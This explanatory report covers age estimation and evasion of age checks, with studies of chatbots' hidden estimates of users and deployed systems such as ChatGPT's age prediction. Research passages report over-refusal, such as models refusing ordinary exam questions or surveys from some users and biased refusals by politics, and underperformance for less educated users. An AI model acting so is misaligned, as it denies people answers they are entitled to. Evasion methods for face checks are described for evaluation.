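A model may also estimate who the user is without being asked. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used linear probes to look for such estimates in Llama 2 Chat 13B. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, for instance that the user is an adolescent.

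To train the probes, Chen and colleagues had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users of a given age, sex, education or social class. They added the words "I think the age of this user is" after the last message and read the activations at that point. On conversations not used in training, the best probes identified the user's age group 98% of the time and sex 94% of the time.

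Nineteen real people then chatted with the model while a dashboard showed its estimates. After six turns, the estimates of age, sex and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. These figures are weak evidence of how well the model detects minors, because every participant was an adult. The "adult" category ran from 18 to 64, so always guessing "adult" would have been right for nearly everyone.

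Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model's estimate of the user affects its answers. If x is the list of activations in one layer of the model and v is the direction that a probe associates with a trait, replacing x with x + 8v pushes the model towards treating the user as having that trait. They did this in ten layers while the model answered 30 questions for each trait. GPT-4 correctly distinguished the answers written for an adolescent from those written for an older adult every time.

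Some of the changes were bad for users. When the estimate was set to low social class, the model said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, though it had earlier suggested some. A participant who made the same change while planning a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an eight-day itinerary. Three participants found that they got more detailed answers when they set their sex to male.

Strongly altering a model's estimate of the user artificially doesn't show how much that estimate matters in ordinary use. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared conversations that contained natural clues, such as a question about playground games, with matched neutral ones. Clues that the user was a child changed the film recommendations of all five models tested, and larger changes in a model's activations tended to accompany larger changes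 in its recommendations. For clues that the user was a teenager, this link was clear only in Llama 3, and on only one of two measures. This is a reason to doubt that such a signal could be used to enforce an age limit of 16 or 18.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) point out in *Reading Between the Prompts* that the imaginary users used to train the original probes mostly revealed their traits through stereotypes, so those probes can't separate a user's identity from a stereotyped topic. They instead trained their own probes on introductions that either stated a trait or gave no information about it, then had simulated users discuss food, drinks, hobbies and character traits with three models.

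Stereotypes still had a large effect. In Gemma 2, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations about stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% of conversations without stereotypes. But when the simulated user asked directly about their own race, sex or age, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time, so asking a chatbot is a poor way to find out what it assumes about a user.

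In Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, the age estimate drifted towards "child" even when the user had given no clue about their age. The probes may be partly responsible, because they were trained on introductions but applied several exchanges later. Still, a service that used such a probe as its age check would wrongly restrict many adults.

### Refusals that depend on the user

*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, then the free version of ChatGPT, refused some users more than others. ChatGPT wrote five short self-introductions for each of several groups, and the researchers put one before each sensitive request. GPT-4o then judged whether the answer was a refusal. The user's politics made a large difference. GPT-3.5 refused conservative requests from 44% of conservative users and 76% of liberal users, and it refused liberal requests from 68% of conservative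 users and 40% of liberal users.

They also report that younger users got more refusals when asking for restricted information, such as how to do something illegal, but this was because users aged 55 to 64 got the fewest. The rates for ages 13 to 17 and 35 to 44 didn't differ significantly, so there is little sign of special caution towards minors. GPT-3.5 did phrase its refusals to minors differently, more often changing the subject than saying "I'm sorry".

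Even the difference for older users may not be due to age. When Li and colleagues compared two sets of introductions for the same racial group, refusals to give restricted information differed significantly between the sets. Each age group had only one set of five introductions, so some incidental detail in them could have produced the apparent age effect.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested three models on ordinary exam and trivia questions, which there was seldom a good reason to refuse. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions from users described as less educated non-native speakers of English, compared with 3.6% when the user was not described. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B hardly ever refused in either case. However, all three models gave less accurate answers to the less educated users on a test of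 common misconceptions.

Later results vary a lot between models. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused political questions from conservative users more often than from liberal ones (34.6% vs. 21.2%), whatever the topic. GPT-3.5, by contrast, had refused users on each side more often when they asked for the other side's arguments. Age, sex and education changed the Llama models' refusal rates by only 2 to 6 percentage points. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that wrongful refusals depended most on the choice of model, then on the task, and only then on the person described. Newer models mostly refused less, though newer versions of Gemma refused more.

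In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B failed to complete a survey about abortion for 60% (21 of 35) of the people described as aged 15 to 18, but for 6.6% of those aged 19 to 24. No other model in the study refused. In some refusals, Llama wrote that the request involved a minor. The model was apparently meant to answer as the person described, so the refusals may reflect a rule against impersonating minors more than a rule about talking to them.

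### Answers to users who seem young

Counting refusals misses much of what a child needs from an answer. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) gave 13 models 500 questions that a child aged 7 to 11 might ask. Each question came in three versions: one plain, one with a hint that the user was a child, such as a mention of a school friend, and one with instructions that stated the child's age range. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on criteria such as safety, simple language and emotional support.

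Hints that the user was a child raised the average score by 0.89 points, while stating the child's age raised it by 1.67, so the models adjusted only about half as much when they had to infer that the user was a child. The hints also raised the share of answers with factual errors from 3.4% to 7.6%. Refusing wasn't always safe, because 84% of answers to self-harm questions without hints refused without giving adequate guidance.

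The low scores on plain questions partly result from the test's design, because the judge marked down answers suited to adults even though nothing suggested that a child was asking. The test also has no adult users, so a model could score well by treating everyone like a child.

Models can give unsuitable answers even when they are told the user's age. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) took requests for recommendations and added a line saying that the user was a teenager. Models gave unsuitable answers more often when the request lacked a warning word such as "explicit" or "vulgar". The small model Qwen3.5-4B showed the same pattern when the line said "child", "thirteen" or "sixteen". The models seem to have relied more on the wording of the request than on the user's age, so a perfect age classifier wouldn't have fixed the problem.

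### What invented users leave out

Most of these experiments use invented users because real conversations with verified ages are hard to get, especially from children. With invented users, researchers can change one detail and keep everything else the same, so a difference in the model's responses is good evidence that the detail affects the model. The experiments provide much weaker evidence of how often real people are affected.

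A language model asked to portray a teenager tends to produce a stereotype. ChatGPT's introductions for women often mentioned being a woman, while those for men didn't mention being a man. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions they generated were caricatures and may have exaggerated the results. A classifier tested on model-written users will look better than it is, because it mainly has to recognise another model's stereotype of a 15-year-old. It may do badly on a 15-year-old who asks about tax law, or a 40-year-old studying for a school exam.

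Real users also seldom begin by describing themselves, and some lie. A real teenager who wants adult answers can avoid mentioning school, but an invented one has no reason to do this unless the experimenter asks. Invented users are not harmed by bad answers, and they don't give up after a refusal or complain about being treated as children.

None of the experiments above measured how often a chatbot mistakes real minors, with known ages, for adults. Researchers could measure this using donated chat histories, the kind of data Zaman and Garimella used. They could ask teenagers and their parents for the histories, confirm the ages and compare the teenagers' histories with those of people in their early twenties. The data would come from real people, although volunteers would differ from other users.

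### Instructions for suspected minors

Some developers publish rules for what a model should do when a user seems to be under 18. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should lean towards age-appropriate answers if direct or indirect signs suggest the user is a minor, but should avoid unfounded assumptions about age when the evidence is indirect or inconclusive. OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for model behaviour, has included principles for users aged 13 to 17 since December 2025. Under these principles, the model should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage them to seek support offline, and neither talk down to them nor treat them as adults.

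Anthropic's two instructions conflict in exactly the cases where a classifier would be unsure. A user who mentions homework and a curfew might be 16 or might be a 19-year-old student living at home, and the constitution doesn't specify how likely it must be that a user is a minor before Claude changes its answers. That leaves room for judgment, and a mistake may do little harm if it only makes the answer slightly more careful. But Claude may also treat two conversations with the same evidence differently, and there is no set threshold against which anyone could check its decisions.

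### Hidden estimates and separate classifiers

A separate text classifier is easier to check. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, includes the full instructions for one. It used GPT-4o-mini to classify Reddit posts by whether the writer was probably aged 13 to 17. A yes required one direct statement of age, one very strong clue plus a moderate one, or at least three moderate clues such as exams and bullying; slang alone wasn't enough. The output was a yes or no with a short summary of the clues. The researchers used it for screening, not as proof of age.

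Anyone with posts by people of known age could measure this classifier's error rates. A company could store each decision with its reasons, or require four moderate clues instead of three if the classifier flagged too many adults. This classifier gives only a yes or a no, while Zhang and colleagues' system also gives a confidence score, though a service would have to check the score's calibration. Zhang and colleagues advise against using the result alone for serious automatic decisions, and want uncertain cases to be open to human review and appeal.

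When a model's estimate of who the user is stays hidden, it normally produces no separate decision that can be stored or appealed. An adult who gets a vague answer about medication can't tell whether the model took them for a child, refuses everyone or answered badly. An outside tester can find a pattern by sending many matched conversations, but this only shows how the model behaves on average and can't establish what happened to one user. A company that runs its own model could read the estimate with a probe, record it and set a threshold, but it would then have built an explicit classifier and would have to test it like any other.

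The dashboard that Chen and colleagues built let users see the model's estimate of them and correct it, somewhat like an appeal. Participants liked this, and it suits hotel recommendations well. It would not work for enforcing an age limit, because a 14-year-old could change the estimate to "adult".

A successful appeal against a separate age classifier may not change the language model's own estimate of the user's age. ChatGPT's account-level age prediction, for example, determines which version of the service a person gets, but the model still reads the conversation and may infer an age from it. A company could try to correct that estimate by putting the verified age into the model's instructions. In tests by Neplenbroek and colleagues, after six rounds on neutral topics, models still favoured the user's stated age group in about 90% of conversations. They kept to the user's stated sex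 less reliably, and when the topics were stereotypical of another gender, Llama's internal estimate was wrong up to 39% of the time. A company that restores an adult's access should therefore also check that the model's answers have changed.

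## Experiments and surveys on evading age checks

An error rate measured on honest users is an average over the pictures they happen to provide, but someone trying to fool the software can choose the picture. In the bell-curve example, a girl of 17 and a half passes a challenge age of 25 only 0.6% of the time. If make-up adds three years to the software's estimate, she passes 6.7% of the time, even though the software's mean absolute error (MAE) on people without make-up hasn't changed. If she shows the camera a picture of her aunt instead, better age estimation doesn't help, because the software correctly estimates that the aunt is an adult.

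### Ways round a check

Evasion methods differ in which part of the system they attack, and more accurate age estimation helps against few of them.

| Type of evasion | Example | Would more accurate age estimation stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed appearance | A child wears make-up | Sometimes |
| Substituted or synthetic image | The software receives an adult's face or an artificial one | No, it has to recognise the fake |
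| Borrowed identity | A child uses an adult's document or login | No |
| False account signals | A child gives a false birth date | Only if the service also checks faces |
| Avoiding the check | A visitor appears to be in a country without the rule | No, the software never runs |

### Drawn-on stubble and lipstick

The most detailed experiment on changed appearance is by Sarridis and colleagues. They selected photographs of children, nearly all under 13, from three public collections (UTKFace, Adience and FairFace) and used a program to draw beard stubble, a moustache, eye make-up or lipstick on each face. Seven models estimated each child's age with and without each overlay. A child passed if the estimate was 13 or over, the minimum age on services such as Instagram. The paired pictures differed only in the overlay, so it must have caused any change in the estimate.

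The main measure is the flip rate, which is the share of children who passed once the overlay was added, among those whom a model had correctly placed under 13 in the original photograph.

| Overlay | Average flip rate | Highest flip rate | Average change in estimated age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beard stubble | 20.8% | 61.4% (MiVOLO) | +2.9 years |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | 39.5% (SigLIP2) | +1.6 years |
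| Eye make-up | 4.8% | 22.4% (MiVOLO) | −0.2 years |
| Moustache | 2.5% | 8.4% (ViT-Age) | +0.1 years |

The flip rate excludes children whom the model already misclassified without an overlay. On the FairFace photographs of children aged 3 to 9, MiVOLO passed 23% with no overlay and 70% with stubble.

The moustache had surprisingly little effect, as the press has reported a child passing a real check with a fake moustache. This may be because the moustache was crudely drawn. When an image generator painted more realistic versions, the average flip rate rose from 2.5% to 15.7% for moustaches and from 20.8% to 36.3% for beards. Lipstick was no more effective in the realistic version.

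A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs poorly predicted how easily an overlay fooled it. On UTKFace, ViT-Age had a mean absolute error of 3.3 years, compared with 8.1 for SigLIP2, yet stubble flipped 37% of ViT-Age's correct decisions and 21% of SigLIP2's. LLaVA-1.6, a general-purpose model that answers questions about pictures, was the most robust. Stubble flipped 7.3% of its decisions on UTKFace and at most 1.4% on the other two collections. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that its training data or design may explain this, but they didn't test either.

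The overlays also affected some groups more than others. On the FairFace photographs, averaged over the seven models, stubble flipped 24.0% of decisions about Indian children and 23.7% about Black children. The figures were 19.2% for Middle Eastern, 17.9% for Latino, 17.7% for white, 15.2% for Southeast Asian and 13.9% for East Asian children. Lipstick had its largest effect on Black children (11.4%) and its smallest on East Asian children (6.1%).

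Girls had higher flip rates than boys for every overlay. The gap was widest for eye make-up (4.8% against 2.4%) and lipstick (10.2% against 7.8%), smaller for stubble (19.2% against 17.9%), and negligible for moustaches (2.0% against 1.9%). The study gives no margins of error for these groups, so the small gaps may be due to chance. Most of the products NIST tested already mistook girls for adults more often than they did boys, and make-up would probably widen that difference.

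No child in the experiment wore real make-up, and none of the seven models was a commercial age-check product. Each model was given a single photograph, without the other signals that a platform might use. The 61% figure therefore does not measure a child's chance of getting past a website's age check with an eyebrow pencil. The results are also of little use for judging age limits of 16 or 18, since some boys of that age have real stubble.

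Similar tricks have worked on real products at least occasionally. In a focus group for *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a report by the British child-safety charity Internet Matters, a mother described catching her 12-year-old son drawing on a moustache. The age check had estimated that he was 15.

### Fake faces and liveness tests

To catch substituted images, many services add a liveness check, which tries to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera. The check may face a presentation attack, in which the user shows the camera something false, such as a mask or a picture on a screen, or an injection attack, in which false video reaches the software without passing through the camera. A product that detects masks well may have no defence against injected video. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) treats liveness detection and the detection of virtual cameras as complementary layers,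 and its own detector doesn't examine the picture.

Results on presentation attacks are more encouraging. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security tested 18 liveness systems. Six were active, requiring the user to do something such as turn their head, and 12 were passive. The best system accepted none of the attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Paravision (2026), one of the vendors, announced that its system was the only passive one to meet all the department's thresholds. An earlier round of tests found that liveness detection could work but rejected genuine users too often, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*.

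Products in use did much worse in *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026). The researchers, at the Politecnico di Milano, identified 15 companies that check ages for pornography sites in Italy, Germany, France and the UK. Ten of them offered age estimation from a selfie. A fake shown on a screen got through at five of the ten, while one form of injection worked at nine and another at seven. No company resisted everything the researchers tried. Four out of eight document checks accepted identity documents that were deliberately easy to recognise as fakes.

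These figures count companies with at least one weakness. The researchers tried several kinds of fake and recorded a success if one worked within three attempts, so "nine out of ten" doesn't mean 90% of fakes pass. Their results also don't measure how many children could carry out the attacks. Lavermicocca and colleagues consider a screen replay realistic for a motivated minor. They think injection requires more technical skill, although someone who worked out a method could sell it to others.

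The results of the government test and the Italian test don't conflict. A very good liveness system exists, but a website can use a much weaker one and still meet its legal duty, or believe it has.

Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, measured how often a defence against injection rejects genuine users. Six adults recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 in which software replaced their face with someone else's in real time. The system prompted them to make a random series of movements and checked the picture for flaws. It missed two of the attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the genuine sessions (11.1%). The study tested identity checks, but an age check would face the same problem.

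The movements made attacks easier to detect. A detector separated attacks from genuine sessions with a score of 0.878 while people held still and 0.988 over the movements that followed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But one type of movement made the fakes from one of the two face-swapping programs harder to detect, perhaps because that program had a feature for handling it. Any list of movements could therefore become outdated as the programs improve.

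The 11.1% is uncertain because it rests on so few sessions. It may also be too low, since the researchers excluded sessions that timed out and didn't record how many there were. Some of those sessions could have come from genuine users, whom a service would probably turn away. All six participants came from one broad ethnic group, so the study can't show whether the system rejects some groups more than others.

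### How often children say they evade checks

Surveys of children suggest that most evasion doesn't involve fooling face-check software. Internet Matters questioned 1,270 UK children aged 9 to 16, and their parents, in September and October 2025. It asked the children whether, in the past two months, they had done any of a list of things "to access features, apps, platforms or websites that you're limited from using" because of their age. About a third (32%) had done at least one. The most common was entering a false birth date (13%), followed by using someone else's login (9%), someone else's device (8%), a VPN (7%) and someone else's identity document (6%). Only 3% had used a random photo to pass a face check.

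AVPA, the trade association for age-check companies, objects in its *Response to Internet Matters report* that a child giving a false birth date is not a failure of age-check technology. This is fair to its members, since a service that only asks for a birth date isn't using their products, but it doesn't excuse the service, which still lets the child in.

The 32% isn't the success rate of evasion, because the survey question doesn't clearly separate attempts from successes and the denominator includes children who had never encountered an age check. Only 53% remembered being asked to verify their age in that period. Some children may also have been reluctant to admit evading checks, because a parent answered the first part of the survey before handing it to them. In the same survey, 46% of children thought age checks were easy to get past, but this reflects the checks' reputation more than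 how well they work.

Of the parents surveyed, 17% had helped their child get past an age check and another 9% had allowed it. One mother said she knew the game her child wanted to play and was happy with it. No age classifier can detect the evasion when a parent completes the check, because the person it assesses is an adult.

For *Early days, early insights* (2026), Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked 357 children aged 10 to 15 why they still had accounts on platforms that are supposed to exclude under-16s. The children answered in March and April 2026, about three months after the ban began, and could choose more than one reason.

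| Reason for still having an account | Share | What happened at the age check |
|---|---|---|
| The platform hadn't asked them to verify their age | 50.2% | It never took place |
| The account listed their age as 16 or over | 37.1% | The platform had a false age on record |
| The platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% | The method made a mistake |
| They used another method, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% | The child deceived it |
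| A parent helped | 10.9% | An adult helped the child get round it |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% | The child started again |
| They used a VPN | 7.4% | The child avoided it |

More children said the check had got their age wrong than said they had fooled it. The two can overlap, because a 15-year-old who hopes to pass as 16 may not need a disguise. The survey also counts make-up and borrowed documents in one category, so it doesn't measure how often children fool face software.

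The VPN figures from the two countries are not directly comparable, because the UK's 7% is a share of all children surveyed and Australia's 7.4% is a share of those who still had accounts. The Australian question also excluded children who tried to keep an account and failed.

Some children use a restricted platform without breaking the rule, because the law covers accounts and a child can watch many videos without one. In the same Australian survey of 803 children, 81.5% had used at least one restricted platform in the previous four weeks, while 42.1% had their own account on one.

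Lueks and colleagues argue that VPNs, helpful adults and shared accounts limit how effective any age check can be. Suppose 1,000 minors want to use a service, 200 of them get in by one of these routes, and the other 800 take a face check with a false acceptance rate of 5%. The check lets in 40 of them, for a total of 240. If better software cuts the rate to 1%, the total falls only to 208. The drop might be smaller still, because some minors stopped by the better software may borrow an adult's login.

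### What the defences cost

One simple defence is to limit the number of attempts. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a progress report on the ban, found that some platforms let users repeat the same check ten times or more, although recommended practice is no more than five. Some platforms also blocked people for only a few hours after they entered an age under 16. A 12-year-old in one of the Internet Matters focus groups said TikTok banned her from livestreaming for only ten minutes each time it detected that she was under 18.

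A strict limit also stops eligible people whose first few selfies were too dark. Besides recording who failed, the platform may need to recognise the same phone or face when that person opens another account.

Another defence is to check a user's age again when there is reason to doubt it, such as a report from a parent. This does little if the platform repeats the same test. eSafety describes platforms that let a reported child take another selfie test, which may well make the same mistake. The regulator wants a stronger second check, such as a bank account or an identity document. That would catch more 15-year-olds, but it would also lock out some 16-year-olds who have neither. Someone could also make a false report to force a person they dislike through the process.

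Attempts to reduce false rejections can make evasion easier. At least one platform invited users who had said they were under 16 to take an age check, in case they had entered the wrong age. It said it wanted to avoid blocking eligible people. eSafety thought it obvious that many 14- and 15-year-olds would take the check in the hope of passing, and facial estimation is weakest at those ages.

Shared and transferred accounts are harder to detect. Lueks and colleagues point out that only continuous age inference might detect that a child has taken over an adult's account, and this requires the service to keep monitoring every user's activity. One company in the Italian study instead compares a new face scan with an earlier one when a user logs in. This makes sharing an account harder, but it apparently means the company keeps data from the original age check.

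Defences against injection can also require more data. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) examines a phone's motion-sensor readings while the user takes a selfie. Real hands move a phone in ways that injected video may not reproduce. A service using this signal would collect movement data as well as an image of the face, and would need another method for people who use a desktop computer or put their phone on a stand.

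Blocking VPNs would affect many people who aren't evading anything, including employees who need one to reach their company's network. Lueks and colleagues consider such restrictions highly undesirable. Of the 154 pornography sites in the Italian study, only one appeared to block VPN traffic. Two others required an age check wherever the visitor seemed to be, so using a VPN wouldn't avoid it, but adults in countries that don't require a check had to complete one too.

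Training on altered images looks like the least burdensome defence, since users don't have to do anything. Sarridis and colleagues left each of their seven models unchanged and trained a small classifier on the features it extracted. They added pictures with overlays to the training data, equal to 1%, 5% or 10% of the number of pictures of children. With 1% added and ordinary training, the classifier built on MiVOLO correctly classified 59% of children under 13 when they had the overlay that caused the most errors. A training method called BPA raised this to 93%. BPA groups the training pictures into clusters and reweights them so that pictures contradicting a shortcut such as "stubble means adult" count for more. The flip rate for stubble fell from 34.3% to 3.7%.

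BPA gave the best results for all seven models at the 1% level. With more altered pictures, ordinary training matched BPA in some cases, and another method, GroupDRO, did worse than ordinary training on several models.

These improvements may not carry over to other disguises, because the classifiers were trained and tested on the same four overlays. The test also included only children, so it can't show how many older teenagers the improved classifiers would wrongly reject. Facial hair is evidence of age, so software that learns to ignore it may be less accurate for a 14-year-old boy who has some.

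### What a 98% detection rate leaves out

New York's rules require age checks to detect 98% of circumvention attempts. The Knight-Georgetown Institute objects that a detection rate makes sense only for a specific set of circumvention techniques, because some work better than others. The measured rate also depends on how often each technique appears in the test.

Suppose a system detects every attempt to use a printed photograph but only half of all injected videos. If 96 of 100 test attempts use photographs and four use injected video, the system detects 98 and meets the standard. With 50 of each, it detects 75. If real users learn that photographs never work and all switch to injected video, the detection rate falls to 50%, even though the system is the same.

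A tester can only count attempts that reach the check. The calculation leaves out children who use a parent's verified account and children whom the platform never checks. The rate also omits honest users. The system that Firc and colleagues tested would come close to New York's standard, at 97.2%, while turning away one genuine session in nine.

The institute would replace the number with a qualitative standard, under which platforms take appropriate steps against the most common methods of circumvention. This would adapt better to new methods, but "appropriate steps" is more open to dispute, so a company with a weak system could more easily claim to comply. A regulator could keep the numbers by requiring a separate detection rate for each named type of attack, together with the share of genuine users whom the same settings reject. The regulator would have to update the list regularly, and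 a company could still fail because of an attack that nobody had thought to include.

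## What deployed systems have shown

Most public evidence about the age classifiers that companies and governments use on real people comes from announcements, leaks, complaints and surveys, and hardly any of it includes an error rate. The best-known exception is an error rate for ChatGPT that a newspaper, not OpenAI, made public.

### ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI announced the rollout of age prediction on 20 January 2026, with the EU to follow some weeks later. It listed the main signals the system uses but gave no error rates. It also said deployment would help it learn which signals improve accuracy, so the first users were in effect helping to test the system.

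Adults had been complaining since a trial a couple of months earlier. TechRadar reported that "more than a few" adult subscribers were getting the teen version. It suggested that new accounts, late-night use and questions about subjects that interest teenagers might be leading the software to classify adults as teenagers. That is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't published how heavily it weights each signal.

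Being misclassified as a teen now restricts adults more than it did in January, when the teen version mainly filtered content such as gore and sexual roleplay. In August OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which also changes how the chatbot talks. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the chatbot shouldn't use romantic language, call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings, and that it reminds users more often to take a break. OpenAI shows no ads in this version, so it also has a commercial reason to keep adults out.

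OpenAI promised in January that adults wrongly placed in the teen version would always have a quick way to restore full access. By November, according to its help page, age verification wasn't available to every account. Adults moved into the teen version by a new prediction could verify their age at any time. Others had to check whether their account offered the option, and a fault in the phone apps was showing it to people who couldn't use it. An adult who had been in the teen version from the start might therefore have had no quick way out. Adults who verify their age are exempt from further predictions.

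### The 12% figure

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's software had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. It also reported that about 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI was then planning an "adult mode" that would allow erotic text chats, and minors misclassified as adults might have been able to use it.

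In January, OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan to launch adult mode. In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely. It said that it wanted to focus on other products and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed, but that adult mode was still coming.

Multiplying the two figures gives 12 million minors with adult access, but this is only a rough upper estimate. Many minors give their real age when they sign up, and OpenAI puts them in the teen version without predicting their age. If half of the 100 million did so and the software misjudged 12% of the rest, six million would have adult access. The phrase "at times" also suggests that the rate varied, and 12% may have been one of the worse results. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* omits that qualification and reports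 that the error happened 12% of the time.

The rate also depends on the ages of the minors in OpenAI's test, which neither account gives. If most were 16 or 17, the rate among all minors would probably be below 12%, because 13-year-olds should be easier to tell from adults.

Still, the number could be higher than 12 million. OpenAI can't count minors without some way of identifying them. If the 100 million were only the minors the software had recognised, and it missed 12% of all minors, the true total would be nearly 114 million, and about 14 million would have passed as adults. Predictions also change over time, so more minors could get adult access at some point in a year than have it in any given week.

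The 12% is almost certainly a share of minors, not of all users. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026, so even if the software had missed all 100 million minors, its misses would have been only about 10% of all users.

OpenAI hasn't published the corresponding figure for adults, the false rejection rate. The hypothetical service with a million accounts, described earlier, also had a false acceptance rate of 12% and a 10% share of minors. About a third of the accounts it flagged belonged to adults, but calculating that share required a false rejection rate. Roughly 900 million adults use ChatGPT each week, so each percentage point of false rejection would put about nine million of them in the teen version.

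### An outside test of ChatGPT

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from October 2026, is a more recent check on false acceptance. Testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. None switched to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, and its funders include makers of some of the products it assesses.

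The test shows that a chatbot can acknowledge a user's age in conversation while the account stays in the adult category. A real 13-year-old who signed up with a false birth date could probably have adult access for at least several days. The false acceptance rate could still be below 100%, because OpenAI's signals include the age of the account and patterns of use over time, and the software may need longer than the test lasted to identify a minor. Testers playing teenagers also don't keep a teenager's hours or have a teenager's history.

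On accounts in the teen version, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute considered warranted. Parents linked to more than a dozen new accounts received no alerts when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. A better classifier would not have prevented these failures, because OpenAI already had the right age category.

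### Meta, YouTube and Roblox

Meta infers age from what people post, like and linger on, who their friends are and when they log in. PBS explains that someone who is offline during school hours, for instance, is probably of school age. YouTube uses watch histories. Since a 2026 update, Meta's software has also searched people's posted photos and videos for visual cues such as height and bone structure. Meta may deactivate an account it judges to be underage unless the owner proves their age.

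Meta published no error rates with the announcement. eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* (2026) lists other missing information, including results by demographic group, accuracy near the ages of 13, 16 and 18, and whether a person reviews a case before Meta restricts the account. It also points out that the person in a picture may not own the account. The software could classify a mother as a child if she mostly posts pictures of her children. It is also likely to classify some children as adults, because many children use an adult's account. Among Australian 8-to-12-year-olds on social media, 54% used a parent's or carer's account.

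Meta said that combining these visual clues with its other signals would "significantly increase" the number of underage accounts it finds and removes. It may well do so, but software that flagged more people of every age would also remove more underage accounts. A count of removals is weak evidence of accuracy unless someone checks how many of the owners were underage. Meta's 2026 settlement with US states requires regular outside audits, which could include that check.

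Roblox, which lets young children sign up, uses face scans to check ages. Users can play without a scan but need a video selfie to chat. Since settlements with Alabama and West Virginia (Biometric Update, *Roblox settles with Alabama, West Virginia, agrees to age checks*), only adults verified as trusted contacts may contact users under 16. Roblox has also introduced separate accounts for young children, older children up to 15, and users 16 or over.

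Under these rules, either mistake can put a child at risk. If the software estimates that a 14-year-old is 17, the child gets an account meant for older users. If it estimates that a 25-year-old is 15, the adult may avoid the limits on contacting children. Raising the threshold, which protects children on a pornography site, would make the second mistake more common on Roblox.

Some users have reported wrong estimates. Matt Kaufman, Roblox's chief safety officer, said in 2025 that the system could estimate the age of people between about 5 and 25 to within one or two years. This is close to the best results in NIST's tests of teenagers if he meant the average error, but would be far better than anything NIST has measured if he meant the maximum error. Even an average error of one or two years would put many 15-year-olds in the category for 16 and over.

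### Australia's account ban

Australian law requires ten platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. The platforms had removed 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, days after the law took effect, and over 310,000 more by the end of March 2026, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia’s new social media law beginning to have an impact*.

The change among children was much smaller than these totals suggest. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports that, in the regulator's survey of 10-to-15-year-olds, the share with an account fell from 52.4% before the ban to 42.1% after it. The share who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks fell from 85.9% to 81.5%. The totals may overstate the change because one child may have had accounts on several platforms, some of the removed accounts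 may have been inactive, and children could open new ones. eSafety reports that most under-16s who had accounts before the ban either kept them or made new ones.

News reports use several figures for how many children remain that measure different things. The last two figures in this table come from ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026).

| Figure | Group | What it counts |
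|---|---|---|
| 42.1% | Children aged 10 to 15 | Having an account on a restricted platform |
| 81.5% | The same children | Using a restricted platform in the past four weeks, with or without an account |
| About 70% | Under-16s, presumably those who had accounts before | Still having accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok |
| 85% | A group aged 12 to 17 | Still using restricted platforms |

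The 85% figure, from a study in the British Medical Journal, is the least useful for judging age checks. It includes 16- and 17-year-olds, who are allowed to have accounts, and it counts use that the law doesn't forbid.

Few of these children had to get past a classifier. The most common reason they gave eSafety for still having an account was that the platform had never asked them to verify their age, which a more accurate classifier would not have changed.

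At the end of March, eSafety said in *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* that it had significant concerns about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, but it did not find that any of them had broken the law. The law requires platforms to take reasonable steps, so to win in court eSafety needs evidence of what each platform did. Showing that many children still have accounts isn't enough. In late May the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told the Senate that she hadn't yet reached a final view.

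To make enforcement easier, the government announced in June that it would double the maximum penalty from A$49.5 million to A$99 million and give the regulator more power to demand documents, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). That power would extend to companies that supply age checks, so it might reveal error rates that the platforms haven't published. By October, eSafety's guidance listed the maximum penalty as A$109.2 million.

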